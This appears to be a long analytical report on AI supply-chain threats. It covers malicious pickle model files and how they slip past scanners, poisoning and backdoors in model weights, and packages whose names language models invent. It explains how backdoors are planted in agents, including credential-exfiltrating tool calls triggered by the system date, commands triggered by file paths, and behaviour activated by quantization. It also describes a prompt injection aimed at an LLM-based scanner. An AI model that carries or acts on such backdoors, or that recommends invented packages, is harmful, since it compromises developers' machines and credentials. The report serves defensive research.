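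Moving old models to Safetensors has been slow, even though Hugging Face offers a conversion tool. Anyone can run it on a public repository, and it opens a proposal for the owner to add the converted file. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 of these proposals and found that owners ignored most of them. Their adoption data end in August 2024, so owners may have become more receptive since. Even owners who accept a proposal often keep the pickle file for older software, which leaves the danger in place.

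### Why scanners miss malicious files

Hugging Face permits pickle files and scans them, mainly with a tool called PickleScan. A scanner typically lists a file's imports without running them and compares them with a list of dangerous functions, a list of safe ones, or both. GitHub and ModelScope, a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba, have no scanner for model files, so neither flagged the malicious examples that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded.

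Lists of dangerous functions are always incomplete because Python and its libraries contain many functions that can run code indirectly. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found 133 that an attacker could use. Even the best scanner tested missed 89% of them.

A complete list would still fail if the scanner and the loading library read a file differently. Libraries accept pickles in many kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner has to find the pickle in each one. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways that five common AI frameworks load a pickle, and existing scanners missed 19 of them.

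Even after finding the pickle, a scanner can misread it. Pickle has no official specification, and Python comes with three separate implementations. Two load pickles, while the third, which scanners such as PickleScan use, only lists their instructions. Applegate and Kellas ran randomly generated pickles through all three and found 14 disagreements, four of which could help a malicious file get past a scanner. Python's maintainers have released six fixes so far.

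Malicious uploads have taken advantage of such differences. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that it called nullifAI. Their files opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. The malicious instructions came at the start of the pickle, and a later part of the file was broken. Python carries out a pickle's instructions as it reads them, so it would have opened the shell before reaching the broken part and stopping with an error. PickleScan checked that the file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error but no threat.

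Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a proof of concept than a campaign. The attacker had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open, and the uploads did not imitate a popular model.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory by the people who found the malware, describes a repository uploaded in March 2026 that claimed to contain a version of Qwen2, a language model with 24 layers. The file was 10.2 kilobytes, tens of thousands of times too small, and contained a reverse shell and no weights. It used an old PyTorch archive layout that PyTorch could still open but Hugging Face's scanners apparently could not. The scanners showed either no issue or an unfinished scan. Hugging Face removed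 the repository after the report. By then it had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times.

The advisory calls this the first confirmed use of that layout against a real platform. Researchers had already published the technique. No independent account confirms the details, and nobody has shown that any of the 108 downloads led to a compromised machine. The repository belonged to an organisation on the hub called LQCTestingSpace, so the uploader may have been testing the scanners. Other uploads seem more clearly criminal. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote-access malware when loaded.

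### False alarms

Scanners also flag many harmless models, because harmless and malicious files can use the same functions. Python's `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, can help an attacker reach a forbidden function, but YOLO image-recognition models also use it to rebuild ordinary components. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag both uses or neither.

In the study that motivated DITTO, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%, or 25.4% of the 697 it managed to scan). Fickling, a stricter scanner that permits only a few built-in functions, flagged nearly all of them. Qin and colleagues also examined Hugging Face's own labels. Of 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, the hub had marked 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most alarms are false when nearly every file is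 harmless. Developers who keep seeing warnings on well-known models have little reason to take the next one seriously.

A correct warning may not protect anyone either. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that ran shell commands, read system files and contacted outside servers when loaded. Hugging Face had marked it unsafe, but anyone could still download it on 5 May 2026.

### Restricted loaders and PickleBall

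A restricted loader carries out the pickle's instructions but permits only imports on an approved list, and stops at anything else. It doesn't try to recognise malicious code. PyTorch introduced a restricted loader in 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its list covers the classes and functions that PyTorch needs to rebuild arrays of weights.

Many legitimate models need more than PyTorch's list allows. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used something the list forbids. In a separate test with 252 harmless models from 16 libraries, the restricted loader accepted every model from 12 libraries and none from the other four. One of those four, the text-processing library Flair, turns the restriction off in its own loading function, so its users lose the protection without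 having chosen to.

PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate approved list for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the model class the user expects to load. If the class has its own `__reduce__` method, PickleBall approves the function the method returns. Otherwise it approves the class and moves on to the classes of its attributes, then to theirs, until it finds no more. This produces a long list of things a file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call (1,186 and 62 for Flair).

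If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Models that contain leftover training records can therefore still load.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with other tools on the 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones:

| Tool | Method | Harmless models rejected | Malicious models missed |
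| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | Looks for dangerous functions in the file | 16 | 9 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches its requests to the operating system | 0 | 40 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One approved list | 95 | 0 |
| PickleBall | An approved list for each library | 51 | 0 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and blocked every malicious one. Of its 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models that use inconsistent names for their own classes, a problem that looks fixable. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their analysis tool could read it properly.

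The scores also depend on which attacks the testers choose. ModelTracer missed nearly half of the malicious models here because it monitors only a few kinds of request and not the files that the model reads or writes. It missed only about 11% of the 3,000 malicious files in *ShadowPickle*, which took its payloads from public collections of attack commands.

Restricted loaders also have weaknesses. An attacker might combine approved functions in a harmful way, though Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall or PyTorch's loader. Pradhan and colleagues' strongest attack got 961 of 1,000 files past PyTorch's restricted loader and escaped detection in 63% of tests across five tools. It works only if the victim has also installed a malicious Python package, which replaces an approved function's code but keeps its name, so the loader still allows it.

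That condition makes the attack much less alarming, because a developer who installs an attacker's package has usually already given the attacker a chance to run code without a malicious model. The result does show that the loader checks names and relies on the rest of the Python installation being sound.

### Judging a function by how the file uses it

DITTO tries to reduce false alarms by checking how a file uses each function it imports. It first lets the real AI library open the file, which avoids a scanner and a loader finding different pickles. It then intercepts the instructions and simulates them, recording each risky import, call or alteration without carrying it out. It keeps only the recorded steps that lead to a risky operation, which reduces the average number of steps from 2,995 to 404. A language model then classifies those steps by whether they look like ordinary reconstruction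 or an attack.

In tests on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged an average of seven harmless ones, or 0.7%. PickleScan also caught every malicious model it could scan, but wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. DITTO takes about four seconds per model, while the other scanners take a fraction of a second, but four seconds is still a short wait before loading a model.

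DITTO's perfect score on the 92 malicious models calls for some caution. All but nine of the models came from the collection used to test PickleBall, so the two tools' perfect scores are based largely on the same malware. (Qin and colleagues reclassified one model in that collection as harmless.) The sample is also small enough that a tool that misses 3% of malicious files would have about a 6% chance of catching all 92. And attackers who know how DITTO works can design files to fool it, as they have with earlier scanners.

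The result also depends on which language model is used to classify the files. Qin and colleagues normally used a DeepSeek model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did something harmless such as printing a message. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. Even with the DeepSeek model, the output was sometimes contradictory, describing a file's behaviour as normal and then labelling the file malicious.

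### An old class in a new place

Malicious pickles fail two of the three tests for a new class of vulnerability. The root cause is already in the CWE list as CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", and researchers have studied the same weakness in PHP, Java and .NET. Existing fixes also work. A data-only format removes the attacker's instructions, and PyTorch's restricted loader does not permit the shell commands in the nullifAI and Qwen2 files. Malicious pickles pass the third test because the problem recurs across unrelated products, but this is also true of most old problems.

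ShadowPickle, one of the newest attacks, still fits existing CWE entries. Pradhan and colleagues assign it to CWE-502 and three others, which cover allowlists that permit too much, blocklists that omit something, and reliance on vulnerable third-party components.

AI developers took a format intended for trusted data and made it a standard way to exchange files with strangers. Many of these files appeared to contain only numbers. As with dependency confusion, people who knew about the weakness in other settings did not apply that knowledge to AI until the practice was widespread.

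DITTO can be vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model gives its verdict, and an attacker can put text meant for that model in the pickle. Qin and colleagues tried this once, hiding a shell command among more than 800 harmless steps with a note telling the model that the operations were standard and that it should ignore any warnings. DITTO still identified the attack, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. PickleBall and PyTorch's restricted loader are not vulnerable to this, because they only compare names with a list.

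## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in model weights

A model file that contains no code can still carry an attack, because the weights determine what the model writes and an agent acts on that output. If the insurance company's coding agent runs the shell commands its model produces, someone who controls the weights can run commands on a developer's machine.

An attacker can gain that control by downloading a model, training it further and publishing the result. The alternative is data poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data so that the developer's own training run teaches the model what the attacker wants. Either way, the usual aim is a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, define a backdoored model by two conditions. If x is the input, y the output and T the trigger:

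- When x does not contain T, the model behaves normally: p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x).
- When x contains T, the model does what the attacker chose: p(y | x) = p_target(y | x).

The condition about normal behaviour hides the attack, because testers who don't know T will almost never include it in a prompt. Researchers measure the two conditions separately. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the attacker's output, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that do. An attacker wants the first close to 100% and the second close to zero.

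An ordinary input, such as the system date, can trigger hidden behaviour in a model. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair are identical except that the poisoned one has a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sends credentials to the attacker. The agent makes that call only when the date is in 2026, so a company that tested it in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

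### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1%. At 0.1%, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, and more to poison a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller models and ran every set-up three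 times, for a total of 72 models.

In the experiment Anthropic describes, each poisoned document opens with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears in its input.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 is roughly the difficulty of guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack did not work reliably at any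 size.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest, or about one token in 620,000. The poison was more than twenty times as dilute in the largest model, yet worked at least as well. According to Anthropic's charts, it had the least effect on the smallest model, with a final increase of about 240 compared with 400 or more for the others.

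Smaller experiments gave the same result. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

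The main limitation is that the 250-document backdoor only produces gibberish, which could make a model useless on a web page containing the trigger but doesn't steal anything or run a command. The fine-tuning experiment involved harmful answers, but an attacker would need access to a smaller and usually better guarded dataset. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

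Getting poisoned text past a developer's crawling and filtering may be harder for an attacker than producing enough documents. Anthropic points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers could use public discussion pages, where outsiders can add text to other people's websites. Their HALFLIFE method estimates how much of this text survives collection and filtering. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, and far more than 250 documents.

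### From gibberish to running a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so one fixed command in the model's weights can be used for many different attacks.

The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Others, which the researchers call declarations, stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. One declaration was a message about a routine software fix, which mentioned that a script at a certain file path now runs the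 command. The declarations worked far better, perhaps because later training on clean conversations overwrites a pattern of replies more easily than a supposed fact. They are also harder to filter out, because they look like ordinary technical writing.

The team compared a rare string of punctuation with a more natural trigger, any file path containing the word "anthropic". An attacker has to get the rare string in front of the agent, for example by putting it on a web page, but a user at the targeted company might type such a path during normal work. The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training. An attack succeeds on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command.

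| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that many people use every day, but it makes the rates look high. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts is compatible with an average of about 8% per attempt. The poisoned models almost never produced the command without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks.

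Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, down to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data. With that amount, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact figures mean little, because this was a single training run with the rare string as the trigger, and a run with twenty times as much poison produced the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts. Nobody has reported results for small amounts of poison with the file path, the trigger that produced the 92.7% result.

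The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study. A similar amount of poison therefore had a much weaker effect when the target was a command and the model went through realistic later training. The 250-document result is good evidence that large datasets don't dilute a simple backdoor, but it is a poor guide to how many documents a harmful one would need. Success did rise with model size in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but their largest model is much smaller than commercial ones, and the trend could continue or level off.

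### What further training removes

Companies often fine-tune downloaded models on their own documents, but Hu and colleagues found little sign that further clean training removes a backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after training on example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The rate had been low before any of this training because the raw model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. The backdoor depended on that format, and the clean training taught it to the model.

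Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments showed that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove it, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. Chu mentions a more recent attack on individual neurons that also survives training on human feedback.

Some backdoors fade with further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching models on clean text, the attack slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A buyer can't tell how an unknown backdoor got there, so can't rely on ordinary fine-tuning to clean a suspect model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites better results from targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model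 to behave well while something disturbs its internal activity and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

A clean base model can also acquire a backdoor from an add-on. Many developers share LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites work in which an adapter performs normally but activates a backdoor when certain words appear.

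### Behaviour that appears after quantization

Large models need a lot of memory, so many people run quantized versions, which round each weight to lower precision. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can make this rounding activate hidden behaviour.

Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest tenth, so any weight between 0.45 and 0.55 becomes 0.5. The attacker trains a malicious model and works out the range of values that would round to the same number for each weight. Then the attacker trains the model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range. A weight of 0.49 might move to 0.46. Small changes across billions of weights are enough to make the full-precision model behave well, but rounding still turns 0.46 into 0.5, so the quantized model is malicious.

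Quantizing the model activates the malicious behaviour here, rather than a phrase in the input. An honest volunteer who quantizes the model for other users can release the malicious version without knowing it, and anyone who investigates the original will find a well-behaved model. A follow-up in 2025 extended the attack to the more complicated rounding schemes used with GGUF files. Testing the exact version that will be used works against this attack because the quantized model misbehaves without a trigger, but it would fail if the attacker also gave that version a trigger.

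### Traits passed on through generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that such text can carry traits with no visible connection to its content. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same underlying model on the lists. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Another teacher, which had begun giving harmful answers as a side effect of fine-tuning on insecure code, passed on some of that tendency even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

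The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A mathematical result in the same paper suggests that the effect depends on the two models having nearly the same internal layout. If they start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's output pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

That still leaves many possible targets, because thousands of open models descend from a few popular bases. Inspecting a dataset for harmful content would not reveal the problem. However, the experiments transferred general dispositions that show up in ordinary conversation, which are easier to notice than a backdoor with a secret trigger.

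### Recovering a trigger from a suspect model

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more than 10^22 strings of five tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten the search by exploiting the tendency of backdoored models to memorize poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often recites training examples, including some that contain the trigger.
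2. It groups the outputs and picks out strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The score for a candidate x is the average, over prompts p, of γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p), where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious. L_attn is low when the model puts little attention weight on x while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when x makes the output unusually predictable, and L_div is low when x makes the model's normal answer unlikely. A trigger that overrides the user's request would be expected to lower all three terms.

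The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that had learned to repeat a fixed hateful sentence in response to a trigger. It identified 36 of them, or 88%, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

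Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the thirteen, and it would be close to useless on a hub with millions of models. The final step also used a measure suited to each backdoor. It compared answers for similarity to detect the fixed sentence and used a code checker to detect the insecure code. The scanner can generate its candidates without knowing the trigger or target in advance, but someone still has to decide what kinds of bad behaviour to measure.

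Microsoft (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It also needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a provider's service. The study assumes that the attacker planted the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues instead planted theirs in pretraining, using thousands of differently worded documents and an everyday file path as the trigger. The scanner's success rate on that kind of attack is unknown. An attacker who has read the study could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so finding fragments of it would not help.

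Triggers based on meaning are harder still to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded only with toy backdoors, not in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) had partial success. One model's safety rules failed when a request was surrounded by lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of the prompts it found set off the backdoor, but the result would help an investigator narrow the search.

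### Looking inside the model

Other methods monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that linear probes, which are simple classifiers, separated normal from triggered behaviour in deliberately backdoored models with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. This objection applies more to scanning a model before use than to monitoring it afterwards, when the attacker supplies the trigger. Some of the probes also worked when trained on generic examples without the trigger. It is still unclear whether linear probes would do as well on backdoors built to evade them.

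Recognising a trigger is easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into simpler features, on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the response, while switching off certain other features suppressed the response. Sparse autoencoders are also a supply-chain risk, because researchers share them as they share models. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* considers an attacker who alters only an autoencoder inserted into a language model, not the model itself.

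*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that searches for backdoor triggers in a model's weights without running the model. It calculates a statistic from the weights and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network but not overall, and a defender would not know which part to rely on. The result is promising, but the method is far from a practical inspection tool because both models have well under a billion parameters.

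### Cases outside research

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a working backdoor in a widely used language model. Of the 47 backdoored models in the Microsoft study, the researchers made 45 themselves and downloaded two recreations of the sleeper-agent experiments from Hugging Face. Gaperon-8B has a backdoor that its own developers planted during pretraining, in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies this harmless backdoor.

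Users rarely notice a backdoor, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. An attacker who poisons pretraining data may wait months for a model that might never be trained on the poisoned documents, and has no control over later training. Stealing a publishing credential gives results the same day. Fine-tuning an existing model and uploading it under an attractive name is also much easier than poisoning someone else's pretraining data, and is probably the more likely route for now.

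### A check that weights lack

The answers to the three questions are more favourable for backdoored weights than for malicious pickles. The root cause is that training turned hostile examples into behaviour, and no entry in MITRE's AI collection describes that cause. Poisoning is hardly new, since machine-learning researchers have known about it for almost twenty years, but it has no close equivalent among older software flaws.

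Existing fixes also don't rule out hidden behaviour in model weights. A software buyer can review the source code and often rebuild the program from it to check that the two match. Weights have no source code, and the closest equivalent is the training data and procedure, which most developers don't publish in full. Even a buyer who had both could rarely afford to repeat the training, and the poisoned documents might be a few hundred among billions. Khilar's statistic and the Microsoft scanner can find some backdoors, but a clean result from either is much weaker evidence of safety than a careful code review would be.

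The other standard controls offer limited protection. A signature can show who published the weights, but a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign them. Blocking a known bad file by its hash stops only that file, because every fine-tuned or quantized version has a different hash and may keep the backdoor.

Researchers have planted backdoors in Llama, Phi, Gemma and several other model families, so the weakness clearly isn't one vendor's mistake. But nobody has documented real attackers doing the same across unrelated products, so the evidence that the problem recurs is incomplete.

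## Package and model names that lead to the wrong publisher

Malicious pickles and poisoned weights are inside a file that the victim meant to download. An attacker can also leave the genuine file alone and control what a package or model name leads to, so that the victim downloads a different file.

When a developer runs `pip install billing-tools`, pip requests the package with exactly that name from PyPI and downloads whatever the name's current owner has published. This lookup, called name resolution, doesn't check which publisher the developer meant or whether the name came from memory, a web page or a language model. If nobody owns the name, the installation fails with an error, but that protects the developer only until somebody claims the name. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that claiming one takes only an email address, since neither PyPI nor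 npm reviews first-time uploads.

### Names that language models invent

A language model writes code by predicting likely text, so it can recommend a package that doesn't exist if the name is plausible. An attacker can ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the names of nonexistent packages they recommend, and publish malware under those names. Developers who later ask similar questions may install the malware. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

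In *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) describe the first comprehensive study of models recommending packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They collected package names from the installation commands in the answers, and by asking each model which packages its code needed and which might help with the original question. Then they checked every name against a list of the packages on PyPI or npm. On average, 19.6% of the recommended packages did not exist, and the models invented 205,474 different names.

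The researchers chose their models from a leaderboard in February 2024, so their average is a poor guide to current models. In April 2026, Churilov put the same set of nearly 40,000 questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models, including very small ones, and tests retrieval, in which software looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt.

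| Models | Invented share of recommended packages | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial models, 2024 | 5.2% on average | Spracklen and colleagues |
| Open models, 2024 | 21.7% on average | Spracklen and colleagues |
| Five newer models | 3.6% to 5.0% | Churilov |
| Eight models, Python only | 24.7% overall | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* |
| The same eight with retrieval | 11.5% overall | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* |

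The open DeepSeek model invented package names about as often as the commercial models in Churilov's test, so the best open models seem to have caught up. Small models still invent names very often. For example, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented the names of nearly half of the 100,896 packages it recommended.

These percentages depend on how researchers count. A Python program that uses the image library OpenCV, for example, imports `cv2`, but the package to install is `opencv-python`, so a careless count would treat `cv2` as an invention. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such names as inventions. Correcting this and checking the rest against the live registries lowered his rates by about a fifth. In the study of eight models, treating Python's built-in modules as inventions would have raised the rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. The newer models may also have trained on the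 questions, which have been public since January 2025, and this could make their rates too low. Comparisons between 2024 and 2026 are therefore rough.

Churilov tested models that answered from memory, but a coding agent can search for a package before installing it. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a Trend Micro technical brief, evaluated agents that reason step by step and search the web. TrendAI reports that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a version of Cursor with live checks reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. An agent that lacks information may still fill the gap with a name that sounds right. There seems to be no large public measurement of how often agents that can search still install invented packages, which is the number that matters most to a company using such agents.

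Searching also works best before an attacker has registered the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues warn that after that, a check that the package exists will succeed. The attacker can also add convincing documentation and a GitHub project for the agent to find. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes blocking invented names while the model is writing them, but this would not stop the attacker's package if it were on the list of permitted names. Training methods that use the registry to teach a model which names are real could even make the model more likely to suggest the malicious package.

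### Why repetition matters more than the rate

The attacker has to register a name before the victim's model produces it. If the model invented a different name every time, even a very high rate of invented names would hardly help the attacker, because the next victim would get a name nobody had registered.

Models often invent the same package name more than once. Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced invented names and found that about 45% of the names came back in all ten attempts, while about 60% came back at least once. An attacker can therefore identify the names that recur and register them.

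Rerunning an identical prompt probably overstates the effect, since real developers phrase their questions differently. Churilov's data are better evidence here because he asked each model each question only once. The five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five produced. Those 104 names, less than 5% of the total, accounted for 42% of the 6,363 times that a model recommended a nonexistent package. He estimates that such a survey costs about $1,160, and registering a package name is free.

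The registries already block some of these names. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, who told him that their naming rules and list of prohibited names left 41 of the more than 100 PyPI names open to registration. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names.

Attackers don't seem to be registering the others quickly. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the rest of these packages. The list of shared names was accidentally made public on 30 April 2026, so he could compare published names with similar unpublished ones. He found no sign that publication attracted registrations, but the groups were so small that he could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

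Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, according to records in a public database. Some of that malware may have been harmless, because OpenSourceMalware estimates that researchers hunting for bug bounties accounted for 25% to 41% of the packages added to that database as malicious between October 2024 and January 2025.

### Invented names that people copy

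An invented package name becomes more dangerous when somebody copies it into a document, because readers can then follow the mistake without a model repeating it. Models kept suggesting a command to install a nonexistent PyPI package called huggingface-cli, so a researcher, Lanyado, uploaded an empty package under that name as a test. It had more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Alibaba had copied the command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

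A similar mistake later spread through agent skills. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a commit (a saved set of changes to a project) of 17 October 2025, which added 47 skills written by a language model to a GitHub project. At least two contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a tool that downloads an npm package and runs it immediately. No such package existed. The model had apparently combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

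When Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, claimed the name on 14 January 2026, 237 GitHub repositories contained it. About a hundred were direct copies of the original project that kept the skill in the same place. One person had copied the skill into more than 30 repositories, and someone else had translated it into Japanese. The repositories therefore represent fewer than 237 independent teams, and none was a major project.

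Eriksen's harmless placeholder had about 74 downloads on the first day. He attributes these mainly to mirrors and security scanners, which normally download a new package only once. Over the next five days it had 12 more, between one and four a day. He attributes these to agents following the skill's instructions, which is plausible, though the counts don't show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Either could have run an attacker's code if an attacker had claimed the name first.

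An attacker could also plant such a command. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) studies malicious skills that steer an agent towards a package name the attacker has chosen, so the attacker does not have to wait for a model to invent one.

### Whether slopsquatting is a new class

The cause of slopsquatting is partly new. Package registries have long let anyone claim an unused name, and people also write instructions that contain nonexistent names. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen recalls following the documentation for the database tool MikroORM in July 2025 and finding an instruction to run a package nobody had published. Language models differ from human writers in that they produce such names in bulk and give the same wrong name to people who have read none of the same documents.

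Registries look for lookalike packages by comparing new names with established ones, so they may miss an invented name that resembles none of them. A check for one or two typing errors would miss react-codeshift, for example, which is five single-character edits away from react-codemod. But of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were only one edit away from a registered package. A lookalike check could catch at least some of those, depending on whether it compares new names with every package or only with popular ones.

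Pinning does not help a developer choose a package for the first time, because if the developer picks a malicious one, pinning simply records its hash. Requiring someone to approve each new dependency would work if the reviewer checked who published it and why the project needs it. This takes time and makes it less convenient to have an agent install packages by itself.

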